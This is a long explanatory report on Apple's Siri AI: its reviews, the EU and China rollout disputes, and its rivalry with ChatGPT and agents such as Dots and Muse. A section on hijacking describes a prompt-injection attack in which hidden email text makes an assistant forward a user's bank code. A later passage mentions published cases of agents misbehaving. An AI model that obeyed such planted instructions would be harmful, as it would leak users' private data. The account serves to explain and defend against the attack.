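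Siri's answer fits Craig Federighi's claim that it doesn't flatter people. But a question about flowers is an easy test that doesn't show how Siri would respond to a lonely teenager talking to it every night, or to someone describing symptoms of a serious illness. The Verge's reviewer acknowledged that this was not a stress test.

Other safeguards protect the user's data and messages but sometimes make Siri less convenient to use. When the reviewer in *Siri AI Hands On* asked for a draft text message, Siri asked whether to send it through Apple's Messages or Meta's Messenger. Answering takes a moment but prevents the message from going out in the wrong app. Users who don't want the new assistant can turn it off in the settings.

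Podfeet was less happy that Siri sometimes required unlocking the iPhone before it would create a reminder. Usually Siri created the reminder without this step, and podfeet was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch each time. A lock that keeps strangers from using Siri is sensible, but people can't plan around it if they can't tell when it will apply.

### From the summer test to version 27.2

The early versions had faults besides wrong answers. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported that Siri kept replying "Uh oh, something went wrong" to simple questions such as when the next Friday the 13th would be. RedShark News found forum complaints about disappearing requests and lost conversations.

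Reviews of the September release describe Siri as more dependable but unfinished. Moren found blank entries among his saved conversations in the Siri app. Two to six weeks after the release, Heer and podfeet were still waiting several seconds for Siri to carry out simple commands.

Apple has fixed at least one fault since then. When podfeet opened an old conversation in the Siri app on a Mac, windows from unrelated programs sometimes appeared. Podfeet reported this to Apple, and it no longer happened in macOS 27.2. Another problem remained at the end of October. If podfeet opened Siri with its keyboard shortcut and then used TextExpander, which replaces short codes with longer text, the Mac pasted whatever podfeet had last copied. Podfeet blamed Siri but was waiting to hear from TextExpander's makers.

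It is hard to measure Siri's overall improvement from these accounts because the reviewers didn't repeat the same requests on each version. Heer's 2018 requests or Pogue's 125 would be good ones to repeat. Apple could also change parts of Siri on its servers without releasing new phone software, so two people with the same version of iOS might have tested slightly different assistants.

### How far the reviews can be trusted

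Grabham gave Siri and Gemini the same ten questions in June (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, 2026) and compared Siri with ChatGPT the same way in July (*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*, 2026). With only ten questions, a score of nine to eight between two capable assistants could easily be luck. Such articles are more useful for showing how the answers differ than for deciding which assistant is better.

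The reviewers are also unusual customers. Most of them write about Apple products for a living, keep years of mail and photos on their devices, and know how to rephrase a request that fails. Owners who store little on their phones or use apps that don't work with Siri would see fewer of Siri's strengths. But heavy users of AI may be harder to please. Viticci was unimpressed at first because he compared Siri with agents that can work alone for hours.

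Much of the praise is relative to the old Siri. Viticci calls the difference "quite dramatic" but concedes that the old Siri was easy to improve on, and Moren says much the same. It is fair to judge the new Siri as a product despite the beta label, which warns people to expect faults, because Apple advertised these abilities in 2024 and now offers them to ordinary customers.

The reviews can't show how many people use Siri AI regularly, but several suggest why that number might grow slowly. Snell was so used to avoiding Siri that he struggled to remember it when he wasn't testing it, and Heer had the same difficulty. Christoffel (2026), who had long used Siri only for a few jobs such as reminders and music, says in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that Pogue's list helped by showing what else to ask. All three had professional reasons to try Siri again, but someone without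 such a reason who gave up on it years ago may not discover that it has improved.

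## Why is it missing from iPhones in the European Union and China?

Apple keeps Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union because releasing it there would require the company to give rival assistants equivalent access to those devices, and it has not agreed with regulators on how to do that. In China, companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public. Apple has registered some of its AI features, but its first release in China does not include Siri AI.

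### The EU's rule

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, requires the largest online platforms to open certain functions to competitors. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which companies are "gatekeepers" and which of their services the law covers. It has designated Apple's App Store, Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

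The dispute is about Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and "effective interoperability" with the hardware and software features that its own services use (quoted in Scott Morton, 2026, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*). So if iOS allows Siri to do something, it must allow other companies' assistants to do it too.

Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels research institute Bruegel, describes four things an assistant needs from a phone, and Siri AI has all of them. People must be able to open the assistant easily, as they do Siri with the side button. It needs context, such as what is on the screen or in the user's messages. It must be able to act inside apps. It also works better if it can use the phone's own resources, including any AI model built into the system. An ordinary chatbot app can hold a conversation without most of this, but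 it can't search the user's text messages for a restaurant someone recommended.

The Commission has not designated Siri itself, but that makes no difference because Siri uses features of iOS. Scott Morton argues that it also doesn't matter whose AI model Siri runs on, since Apple still controls the operating system.

| System | Designated under the DMA? | Siri AI in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| iOS (iPhone) | Yes | No |
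| iPadOS (iPad) | Yes | No |
| macOS (Mac) | No | Yes |
| visionOS (Vision Pro) | No | Yes |
| watchOS (Apple Watch) | No | No |

The designations explain the whole pattern except the Apple Watch. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) says that Siri AI on a watch needs a paired iPhone that also has it. Several early reports missed this requirement, including The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), which told EU readers they could use Siri AI on an Apple Watch.

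Article 6(7) allows Siri AI but requires equal treatment, so Apple can comply either by sharing the features or by keeping them from everyone, itself included. If Apple released Siri AI without sharing the features, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20 per cent for repeated violations.

The law also lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its system, as long as they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. Much of the argument is about how much this exception allows.

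### Two accounts of the same talks

Apple announced the EU delay on 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI. It said regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device. Under that reading, a rival assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user being able to see and control what it did.

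Apple said it had designed a safer alternative called Trusted System Agent. This would act as an intermediary between the phone and other companies' assistants and let them use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to release Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal Apple made.

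The Commission replied the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" in the EU (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press). Regnier said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law. He compared this to a driver asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

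Apple and the Commission may be describing the same plan. If Apple had started in September 2026, some rivals might have waited until March 2028 for access that Siri had from the first day. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, but it would have acted as an exemption during those months. The Commission is reasonable to worry about a head start, because people get used to an assistant and may not switch once others catch up.

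The Commission's account has a weakness too. Its Q&A says Apple "did not develop a concrete proposal" that would comply, beyond asking for the exemption. This is hard to reconcile with Trusted System Agent unless officials had reviewed the design and found that it fell short. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* transcribes remarks in which Regnier hinted at this, saying Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's own privacy and security standards.

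The design might settle whether Apple's proposal treats Siri and rival assistants equally, but Apple has published only a brief description of it. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that the proposal would have limited the data virtual assistants could access. That could be equal treatment if the limits also applied to Siri, but not if they applied only to rivals. Someone asked the Commission for its correspondence and meeting notes with Apple about the proposal, but its competition department refused, according to the request page *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent" architectural proposal*.

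### How hidden instructions hijack an assistant

Apple's statement says researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change account settings. It doesn't name the research, but the weakness is real. Specialists call it prompt injection. An attack on an assistant that can read and send email might work like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's email.
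2. The assistant fetches the new messages and gives them to its language model, together with the user's request.
3. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence meant for the model. It tells the model to find the latest sign-in code from the user's bank and forward it to a certain address. The sender has made the text white on a white background, so the user never sees it.
4. The model treats the sentence as part of its task, searches the mailbox and sends the code.
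5. The user gets an ordinary summary.

The same trick works with a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared document, because a language model receives everything as one stretch of text. Conventional software keeps instructions apart from data, so an email program doesn't carry out an instruction just because it appears in an email. A language model has to infer which sentences are instructions. Developers can label text that comes from outside and train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

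An attacker can steal something this way only if the assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send something out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft, but an assistant needs all three to do what Apple advertises, such as finding a detail in a user's mail and writing to someone about it.

### Is a rival's assistant more dangerous than Siri?

Siri AI has the same basic weakness, because it also gives a language model text that other people wrote and lets the model choose actions. So the hijacking argument, taken alone, supports putting safeguards on every assistant with these powers, including Apple's.

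Opening the phone to other companies' assistants could still increase the risk. Apple can correct Siri's model and the operating system together, but it can't correct another company's model. A dishonest developer could also release an app that poses as an assistant to collect people's messages. A person who uses two assistants also gives an attacker two chances. If, for illustration, each assistant followed a particular hidden instruction 1 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, an attacker who reached both would succeed almost 2 per cent of the time.

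A rival's model might also resist these attacks better than Apple's, but Apple does not appear to have published results showing how often Siri AI resists them.

Apple has a stronger case on privacy, where the risk doesn't depend on an attacker. Another company's assistant would probably send a user's messages to ordinary servers instead of a system like Private Cloud Compute, so the user would have to rely on that company's promises.

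Scott Morton thinks Apple's privacy argument fails anyway, because people who choose such an assistant are asking it to read their email, Apple can set standards for the companies that want access, and Apple has in effect already let Google offer AI services on the iPhone. The first two reasons are good, though someone who agrees to share a mailbox also shares what other people wrote in it. The third is weaker, because Apple says Google can't see what people ask Siri, whereas the maker of a rival assistant normally could. Regnier's remark that Siri AI is "powered by Google" has the same problem.

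The Mac also weakens Apple's argument. Macs hold many of the same messages, photos and files as iPhones, and macOS lets people give other companies' programs access to their files and control over other apps. So an AI agent can already do on a Mac much of what Apple says would be dangerous on an iPhone. Apple could answer that iPhone owners expect stricter separation between apps, and that many more people would be exposed. But then the risk on an iPhone would differ from the risk on a Mac only in degree, which is hard to reconcile with citing the danger as a reason to refuse such access.

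### What an intermediary would change

Apple hasn't explained in detail how Trusted System Agent would work, but any intermediary of this kind would receive an assistant's request for data or an action, check it, and return only the result. The table shows what such a design could do in principle.

| Danger | How an intermediary could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions mislead the assistant | Limit how much data the assistant gets, and ask the user before anything leaves the phone | Users who approve requests without reading them |
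| The assistant's maker misuses personal data | Hand over only what the request needs | Misuse of whatever it hands over |
| A dishonest app poses as an assistant | Refuse apps that haven't passed a check | A developer who passes the check and changes the software later |

In the bank-code attack, the model would still follow the attacker's instruction, but the intermediary could stop the email and show the user the unfamiliar address. That would be a real improvement, and Apple's schemas for app actions already limit Siri in a similar way.

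Whether an intermediary satisfies the DMA depends on how it treats Siri. If it asked users for approval twice whenever ChatGPT added a dinner to the calendar, but let Siri add one without asking, people would soon prefer Siri, even if ChatGPT's model were better. Scott Morton notes that platforms have used burdensome warnings and permissions to defeat similar remedies. The simplest way for Apple to avoid suspicion of favoring Siri would be to send Siri's requests through the same checks.

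### The decision on Android

The Commission has already addressed these questions for Google. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival assistants use the Android features that Gemini uses. It published draft measures in April and adopted binding ones on 16 July (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The binding measures cover 11 features. According to BTW Media, these include voice activation, information about what the user is doing, actions across apps and AI models on the device.

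The measures include protections like those Apple said regulators would not allow. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026) found that, under the final decision, access to five of the features requires certification through a scheme Google runs. Google may check competitors for security and privacy risks before granting them access, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*.

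Apple made its complaint before the final decision, so it couldn't have known about the certification scheme. But the April draft, which was already public, required users' consent, allowed Google to set conditions for companies that wanted access, and let assistants control other apps only under the user's supervision. Apple may have heard something harsher in its private talks about iOS. Still, its description of the EU's demands doesn't match what the Commission had proposed for Android.

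The timetable in the Android decision helps Apple's case. Google has until 1 August 2027, more than a year after the decision, to make most of the changes, and Gemini keeps its advantage until then. The draft had set 1 January 2027 for most of them. Regnier said the Commission "won't give any exemptions", but it gave Google a long transition. The cases differ because Gemini was already using these features when the proceedings began, whereas Apple wanted to add new ones. But that difference may matter little to a European company trying to compete with Gemini on Android.

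Google objected to the decision on much the same grounds as Apple, warning that opening Android could expose sensitive data and system functions to outsiders. Yet Google would also benefit from an open iPhone, because its Gemini app could do far more there. The fact that both companies object may mean that the risk is serious, or that neither wants to share an advantage.

### Where the EU dispute stands

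Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. An EU spokesperson described the call as "constructive", but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, saw little sign of any agreement. In August, Lefebvre (2026) reported in *Siri AI en Europe* that Apple still had no clear timetable. As of early December, neither side appears to have announced a settlement, a formal proceeding over Siri AI or a release date.

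A court has little to decide so far. The Commission accepts that Apple may choose not to release a product, so it can't fine Apple under Article 6(7) for leaving Siri AI out. It could instead open a specification proceeding, as it did with Google, to set out what Apple has to do without ruling on whether Apple has broken the law. This takes up to six months, so a proceeding that began in December 2026 would normally end by June 2027.

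The Commission had already opened two such proceedings in September 2024, one about how iPhones work with other companies' headphones and watches and one about how Apple handles requests for access. Apple challenged the resulting decisions in the EU's General Court in 2025. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for users' control over technology, reported in March 2026 that developers had made 56 formal requests for access and that none had led Apple to build anything new, according to The Next Web. The count doesn't show how many of the requests were reasonable, but it helps explain why regulators might not want to rely on an 18-month promise.

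Apple withheld the first Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones in October 2024 and released them there the following spring without a similar fight. Siri AI is harder to release there because it does more inside other apps, so Apple would have more to share.

The delay has drawbacks for both Apple and the EU. Europe accounts for nearly 27 per cent of Apple's sales, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, though Apple's accounts include India, the Middle East and Africa in the same region. European developers can't test their iPhone apps with Siri AI, so those apps may be less ready if it arrives. EU iPhone owners currently have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same capabilities. Markeviciute (2026), in a column for Euronews, asked what measurable benefits consumers get from the DMA in return for such delays. The Commission points to browsers.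 Mozilla reported that Firefox use on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the law gave people a choice of browser, but the Commission can't yet show a comparable benefit for AI assistants.

### China's approval rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Each company is also responsible for what its model produces, which must reflect "core socialist values" and must not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the government.

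So Apple couldn't simply turn on the features it offered elsewhere. It also couldn't send difficult questions to ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. In February 2025 The Information reported that Apple had first chosen the search company Baidu as its main partner but was dissatisfied with Baidu's progress, and had considered models from Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Apple settled on Alibaba, whose models are called Qwen.

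Apple Intelligence briefly went live in China by accident in March 2026, before Apple had permission. In July the regulator registered Apple's on-device AI service, and *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) named Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners. In October Tate reported that Alibaba's models also had clearance for use in Apple Intelligence.

Apple announced its plans on 31 October. *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, says developers could test the Qwen features from 4 November and that Apple would release them in December with iOS 27.3. According to MacRumors, that version was still in testing in mid-November. The first release also includes live translation, summaries of email and notifications, and tools for rewriting text.

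Qwen's role is similar to the one ChatGPT has had in other countries since 2024. Siri can send it a question, photo or document after asking the user's permission, and people can use it to write text or identify what the camera is pointed at. Alibaba says it won't train its models on these requests. Qwen's answers will have to follow Chinese content rules.

The December release leaves out Siri AI, and China Daily gives no reason. One likely obstacle is that the July registration covered a service that runs on the device, while Siri AI also depends on Apple's servers and, for its hardest requests, on a model in Google's data centres. China blocks most of Google's services, so Apple would probably need to replace that model or run it elsewhere, and then get approval for the server models too. The reported plan for Campos allowed for such a change, and Apple had already tried Chinese models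 with it. The company has given no date for Siri AI in China.

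## How does Siri compete with ChatGPT, Gemini and personal agents?

Siri AI's main advantage over ChatGPT is that it's built into the iPhone. People can start it with the side button, it can search their messages and photos, and Apple doesn't charge extra for it. ChatGPT has stronger models and runs on nearly every kind of phone and computer, but OpenAI has no operating system of its own. Google has both a leading family of models and its own operating system, Android. Gemini has much the same privileges on Android as Siri has on an iPhone, but on an iPhone it has only those of an ordinary app.

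Since autumn 2026, people have also been able to choose personal agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Meta has one called Muse and OpenAI has one called Dots, but Apple has not released one.

### Does Siri threaten ChatGPT?

Federico Viticci of MacStories predicted in July 2026 that Siri's chat features would "pose a serious threat to OpenAI" and its hold on the many people who use ChatGPT for free. Apple's models felt to him like models from two years earlier, far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. But he found Siri intelligent enough for routine tasks, and unlike Claude and ChatGPT, it could do them across the whole phone.

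Siri doesn't need the best model available to tell someone how long to boil an egg. If they can get a correct answer by holding the side button, they have no reason to open ChatGPT, and OpenAI loses a chance to sell them a subscription later.

App Store rankings suggest that people still want alternatives to Siri. The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that ChatGPT and Claude were among the top five free apps on 19 November, two months after Apple released Siri AI. Muse ranked second, behind TikTok. But these rankings mostly reflect new downloads, so they don't show whether existing ChatGPT users were opening it less often.

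OpenAI's experience suggests that being built into the iPhone isn't enough to attract users. ChatGPT has worked through Siri since 2024, but OpenAI says few people used it there. However, they had to go through the old Siri, which many had given up on.

Many ChatGPT users also can't switch to Siri AI, because they have an Android phone or an iPhone older than the 15 Pro, or live in the European Union. Viticci's prediction is therefore most plausible for short questions from people with recent iPhones. They may keep ChatGPT for harder work, as he does, so OpenAI could keep them as customers but get fewer of their questions.

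OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also release improvements faster than Apple, which saves most of its big changes for September. In one week in November, Google overhauled its agent, Tasks, and let Gemini control a Mac. Anthropic had recently opened its agent, Duet, to more testers.

### Other chatbots on Apple's devices

People can use ChatGPT without leaving the Siri app. They hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose Siri or ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Gemini and Claude were not on the list in June, but Mendes thought Apple could add other chatbots later. Apple can also give ChatGPT's role to another company, as it plans to do in China with Alibaba's Qwen.

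Users can choose ChatGPT in the Siri app, but it doesn't get Siri's access to the phone, so they have to find and paste in any message it needs.

Like any developer, Google and Anthropic can connect their iPhone apps to Siri through App Intents. Siri could then open an old Claude conversation, for example. But this wouldn't let Claude replace Siri, because App Intents gives Siri access to an app's content and actions without giving that app access to other apps' content and actions.

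Rival assistants can do much more on a Mac. With the user's permission, ChatGPT and Muse can operate apps there, so they can reach much of the personal data that gives Siri its advantage.

Apple is making that permission harder to grant. The Straits Times reports that in the test version of macOS 27.3, ChatGPT users had to complete 14 steps to allow this kind of control, up from four. Apple also added screens with prompts to reconsider. Apple said the change protects customers, but some AI companies and users saw it as an attempt to slow competitors.

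Some warning makes sense, because a program that controls a Mac can read and change nearly everything on it. But one clear screen could explain the danger. Ten more steps mostly add effort, and Siri users don't have to go through them.

### Apple and OpenAI in court

Apple still offers ChatGPT through Siri, even though the two companies are suing each other.

OpenAI's partnership with Apple disappointed OpenAI early on. In a court document that became public on 23 September 2026, OpenAI said it had hoped Apple's promotion would improve its image and bring in subscribers. A month after the ChatGPT feature launched, OpenAI lowered its forecast of how many people would use it each week. These details come from 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Financial Times. TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’* quotes OpenAI as calling the feature "dramatically underperforming".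 OpenAI had considered suing Apple over the deal, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI had a reason to play down the partnership, because two of Elon Musk's companies, xAI and X Corp, were suing it and claimed the deal gave ChatGPT an unfair advantage. OpenAI replied that its market share had been falling as rivals gained users. The lowered forecast is stronger evidence, if OpenAI's records confirm it, because it predates the lawsuit by months.

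Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025, seeking billions of dollars. Both defendants denied the claims and said their deal had never been exclusive. On 14 September 2026, the day Apple released Siri AI, the plaintiffs asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple. Constantin (2026) points out in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that a voluntary dismissal doesn't establish who was right. The claims against OpenAI continue. The court refused OpenAI's request to see the settlement because it considered the terms irrelevant to those claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

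The other dispute is about hardware. Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July, saying it had used stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). In October OpenAI made a similar accusation, saying an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased OpenAI devices to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had looked for OpenAI's confidential information and found none.

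OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. It claims that Apple unlawfully pressured suppliers not to work with OpenAI and restricted Apple employees to make them harder to hire, according to reports collected in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026). OpenAI also alleges that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*). Apple called the countersuit an attempt to distract from Apple's own case and said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information.

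OpenAI's devices could help ChatGPT compete with Siri by giving it a button of its own and full access to the system, both of which ChatGPT lacks on an iPhone. The first device is reportedly a screenless speaker that can move.

### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an agent keeps working towards a goal. The agent's software gives a language model the goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses it to choose the next action. This can go on for hours. The software can also start the model on a schedule, or when an email arrives, so the user doesn't have to ask each time.

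Siri AI already does a little of this when it searches for a message and then adds a dinner to the calendar. But it normally handles short requests while the user waits.

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026. Capelouto's *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026) notes that they work with the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The Dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund.

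A Dot runs on OpenAI's servers, where it has its own virtual computer. *OpenAI’s Dots* describes Voorhees's first few days with one. At first, it could use only the tools already connected to ChatGPT, and only with permission. It asked for more access as tasks required it, and Voorhees found these requests natural rather than annoying. But the Dot could control only one Mac at a time, and the ChatGPT app had to be open there. Each user could have only one Dot, so conversations about different projects were mixed together, and search didn't cover them.

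Dots use a lot of computing power, which made them expensive at first. Individuals needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December OpenAI added Dots to the $20 Plus plan, which more efficient models made possible (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Dots can also now sign in to websites with saved passwords, and Plus subscribers in the United States can approve purchases through a feature called Wallet. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people use Dots.

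Meta's Muse, which can reserve a restaurant table, book travel and prepare a news briefing, reached a large audience sooner. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to the Singapore news service CNA. That figure doesn't measure how many people still use Muse or trust it with anything important. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents OpenAI's cheaper access to Dots as a response to Muse.

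*OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* (Siegler, 2026) questions whether OpenAI has found the right form for an agent. Siegler was "sort of confused" by the launch of Dots, which appear as colourful cartoon faces, and thought they were split between work and play.

### Rebooking a cancelled flight

Suppose an airline emails late at night to say it has cancelled tomorrow's flight to Austin. The table compares how Siri AI and a Dot might handle this, based on the features Apple and OpenAI describe rather than on a test.

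| Step | Siri AI | A Dot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cancellation | The user reads the email and asks Siri for help | The Dot finds the email, if the user has connected their mail |
| Find another flight | Siri searches the web and checks the calendar | The Dot compares flights on several websites and can keep checking overnight |
| Change the booking | Siri may open the airline's app, but the user makes the change | The Dot signs in to the airline's website and asks the user to approve any payment |
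| Tell the hotel | Siri drafts an email for the user to approve | The Dot drafts the email and sends it, if the user allows this |
| Watch for more changes | The user checks the flight or asks Siri again | The Dot keeps checking and reports any problem |

The Dot could save someone an hour on the phone, but Siri might choose a better flight. If a friend has texted, "I can only pick you up before six," Siri can find that message on the iPhone. The Dot can't read it from OpenAI's servers unless the user has given it access to a Mac that has the same messages. Without that access, the Dot might book a flight that lands at eight.

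Apple is narrowing the gap in what Siri can book. The Straits Times reports that iOS 27.3 prepares Siri to reserve a car or a restaurant table through other companies' apps. The user would still have to start each task, so Siri wouldn't act on the cancelled flight until they had read the email and asked for help.

### Apple's own agent

Apple is building an agent but has not announced one as a product. Bloomberg reported the plan in early November 2026. Later that month Apple advertised for a senior engineering manager to work on an assistant that can "use a computer the way a capable person does". The assistant would browse the web, write code and work across apps, and could divide a task among several specialized agents. Apple says it aims to make such tools "capable, reliable and safe" (Washenko, 2026, *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent*).

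The job listings are good evidence because Apple wrote them, but they don't include a release date. Bloomberg reported that Apple hoped to introduce the agent as early as the end of 2027 and was still early in development. John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive, has been pressing Craig Federighi to move faster and be bolder with AI.

That date would put Apple more than a year behind Muse and Dots. Chawake (2026) argues in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri trailing. OpenAI took only nine weeks to extend Dots from its Pro plan to the much cheaper Plus plan. People who have spent months connecting their accounts to an agent and teaching it their preferences may not want to start again with Apple's.

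Apple can update Siri between its yearly releases. It plans to add the new booking features in a mid-cycle update and can improve its server models at any time. Even if a product is late, Apple can put it in front of a huge number of people, and investors seemed to take that threat seriously. After Bloomberg reported on the job listings, Meta's shares fell nearly 2 per cent in late trading and Anthropic's fell more than 3 per cent. But one evening's trading is weak evidence of how well an unreleased product will do.

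The best argument for waiting is that agents can make expensive mistakes. An agent that books the wrong flight may lose the fare, while a chatbot that suggests it wastes only a minute. Suppose an agent saves its owner half an hour per booking but makes a $400 mistake once in every 50 bookings (these figures are invented). The mistakes cost an average of $8 per booking, so the agent is worth using only for someone who values their time at more than $16 an hour. If it made mistakes five times as often, that threshold would rise to $80 an hour.

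There is already some evidence that personal agents can be unsafe. The Straits Times has reported early safety mishaps with Muse, and Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, has warned people not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Most date from May or June, before OpenAI released Dots, so they show a general weakness of agents rather than a fault in Dots.

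Apple's job listings address this risk by calling for "strong permission models, sandboxing and transparency". Sandboxing means confining a program so that its mistakes can't spread. An agent that also reads email from strangers needs such limits to reduce the harm from hidden instructions.

But a company can be cautious without delaying a release. OpenAI limits some of the damage by asking people to approve purchases, and it first released Dots to a small group. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that this would help the company learn how people use them. Apple can study its rivals' published mistakes while it waits, but it can't learn how iPhone owners would use its agent until some of them have it.

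## How much of the January report proved right?

Bloomberg's January article on Campos relied on unnamed sources, as do its reports about Apple's planned agent, but readers can now check most of the article against the finished product. Gurman was right that Apple was building a chatbot version of Siri for release in September. He was wrong that Apple would not release the separate Siri app, and that a smaller Siri update would come first, in iOS 26.4.

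### Claim by claim

The first column follows the full text that The Star reprinted. "Unknown" means that Apple has neither confirmed the claim nor ruled it out.

| What Bloomberg said in January | What Apple did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Apple would unveil the chatbot at WWDC in June | Announced Siri AI on 8 June | Right |
| It would release it in September | Released it on 14 September, as a beta | Right |
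| People could speak or type | Both work | Right |
| They would open it by saying "Siri" or holding the side button | Both work, and Apple added a swipe from the top of the screen | Right |
| It would use personal data and what was on the screen | It does both | Right |
| It would analyse uploaded files | Users can add images and documents to a conversation | Right |
| It would answer questions with summaries from the web | It does | Right |
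| Those answers would include citations | Apple's announcements don't mention citations | Unknown |
| It would replace the existing Siri interface | It does for people who turn on Siri AI, while others keep the older Siri | Partly right |
| It would work in Apple's core apps, including Mail, Photos and Xcode | It works in Mail and Photos, but Apple did not announce it for Xcode | Partly right |
| It could find a photo, crop it and change the colours | Siri finds photos and can edit them, but Apple does not list these edits | Partly right |
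| It would generate images | Apple offers this in Image Playground | Partly right |
| Apple might drop Spotlight | Siri took over search on the iPhone, but Spotlight remains on the iPad and Mac | Partly right |
| Google servers with TPU chips might host it | One model runs in Google's data centres, on Nvidia chips | Partly right |
| The new systems would otherwise bring few big changes | Apple made them faster, but also added extensive parental controls | Partly right |
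| Customers would not get a separate Siri app | Apple released one | Wrong |
| A smaller Siri update would arrive in iOS 26.4 | Apple held its features back for Siri AI | Wrong |
| Apple might sharply limit what the chatbot remembered | Apple has said little about memory between conversations | Unknown |
| The code names were Campos, Rave and Fizz | Apple has not confirmed them | Unknown |
| The models were versions 10 and 11, and version 10 had 1.2 trillion parameters | Apple has not confirmed this | Unknown |

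Seven of these 20 claims were right, seven partly right and two wrong. The totals depend on how one divides the article into claims. Some of the successes were easy to predict, since the June and September dates followed Apple's usual schedule and Siri already accepted speech and typing.

Two of Gurman's claims were largely right and deserve more credit because they were riskier. Seven months after Apple's executives said a chatbot wasn't the goal, he reported that the company would make one. He also reported that Apple might run it on Google's servers, although Apple had built its own server system to protect people's privacy. Apple does use Google's servers, but only for its most capable model.

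### Where the product differs from the forecast

The new interface appears only if people turn on Siri AI. Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit* found that in the summer test version, turning it on made a swipe down from the top centre of the screen open Siri instead of the list of notifications.

Gurman's claim about Spotlight is harder to judge, because Apple merged Spotlight with Siri more than it dropped it. In January, he wrote only that Campos "may let Apple jettison" Spotlight. On the iPhone, a box labelled "Search or Ask" replaced the old Spotlight search, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. But Apple still uses the name Spotlight in its release notes, reproduced in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026). Digital Trends' *3 Siri AI features that have genuinely improved my day-to-day life* also calls the iPhone's search Spotlight, and says it has "gained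 superpowers".

Developers can now converse with AI in Xcode, but not with Siri. Apple (2026) announced that they could use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to plan work and ask questions. It mentioned Siri only as something developers could connect their own apps to.

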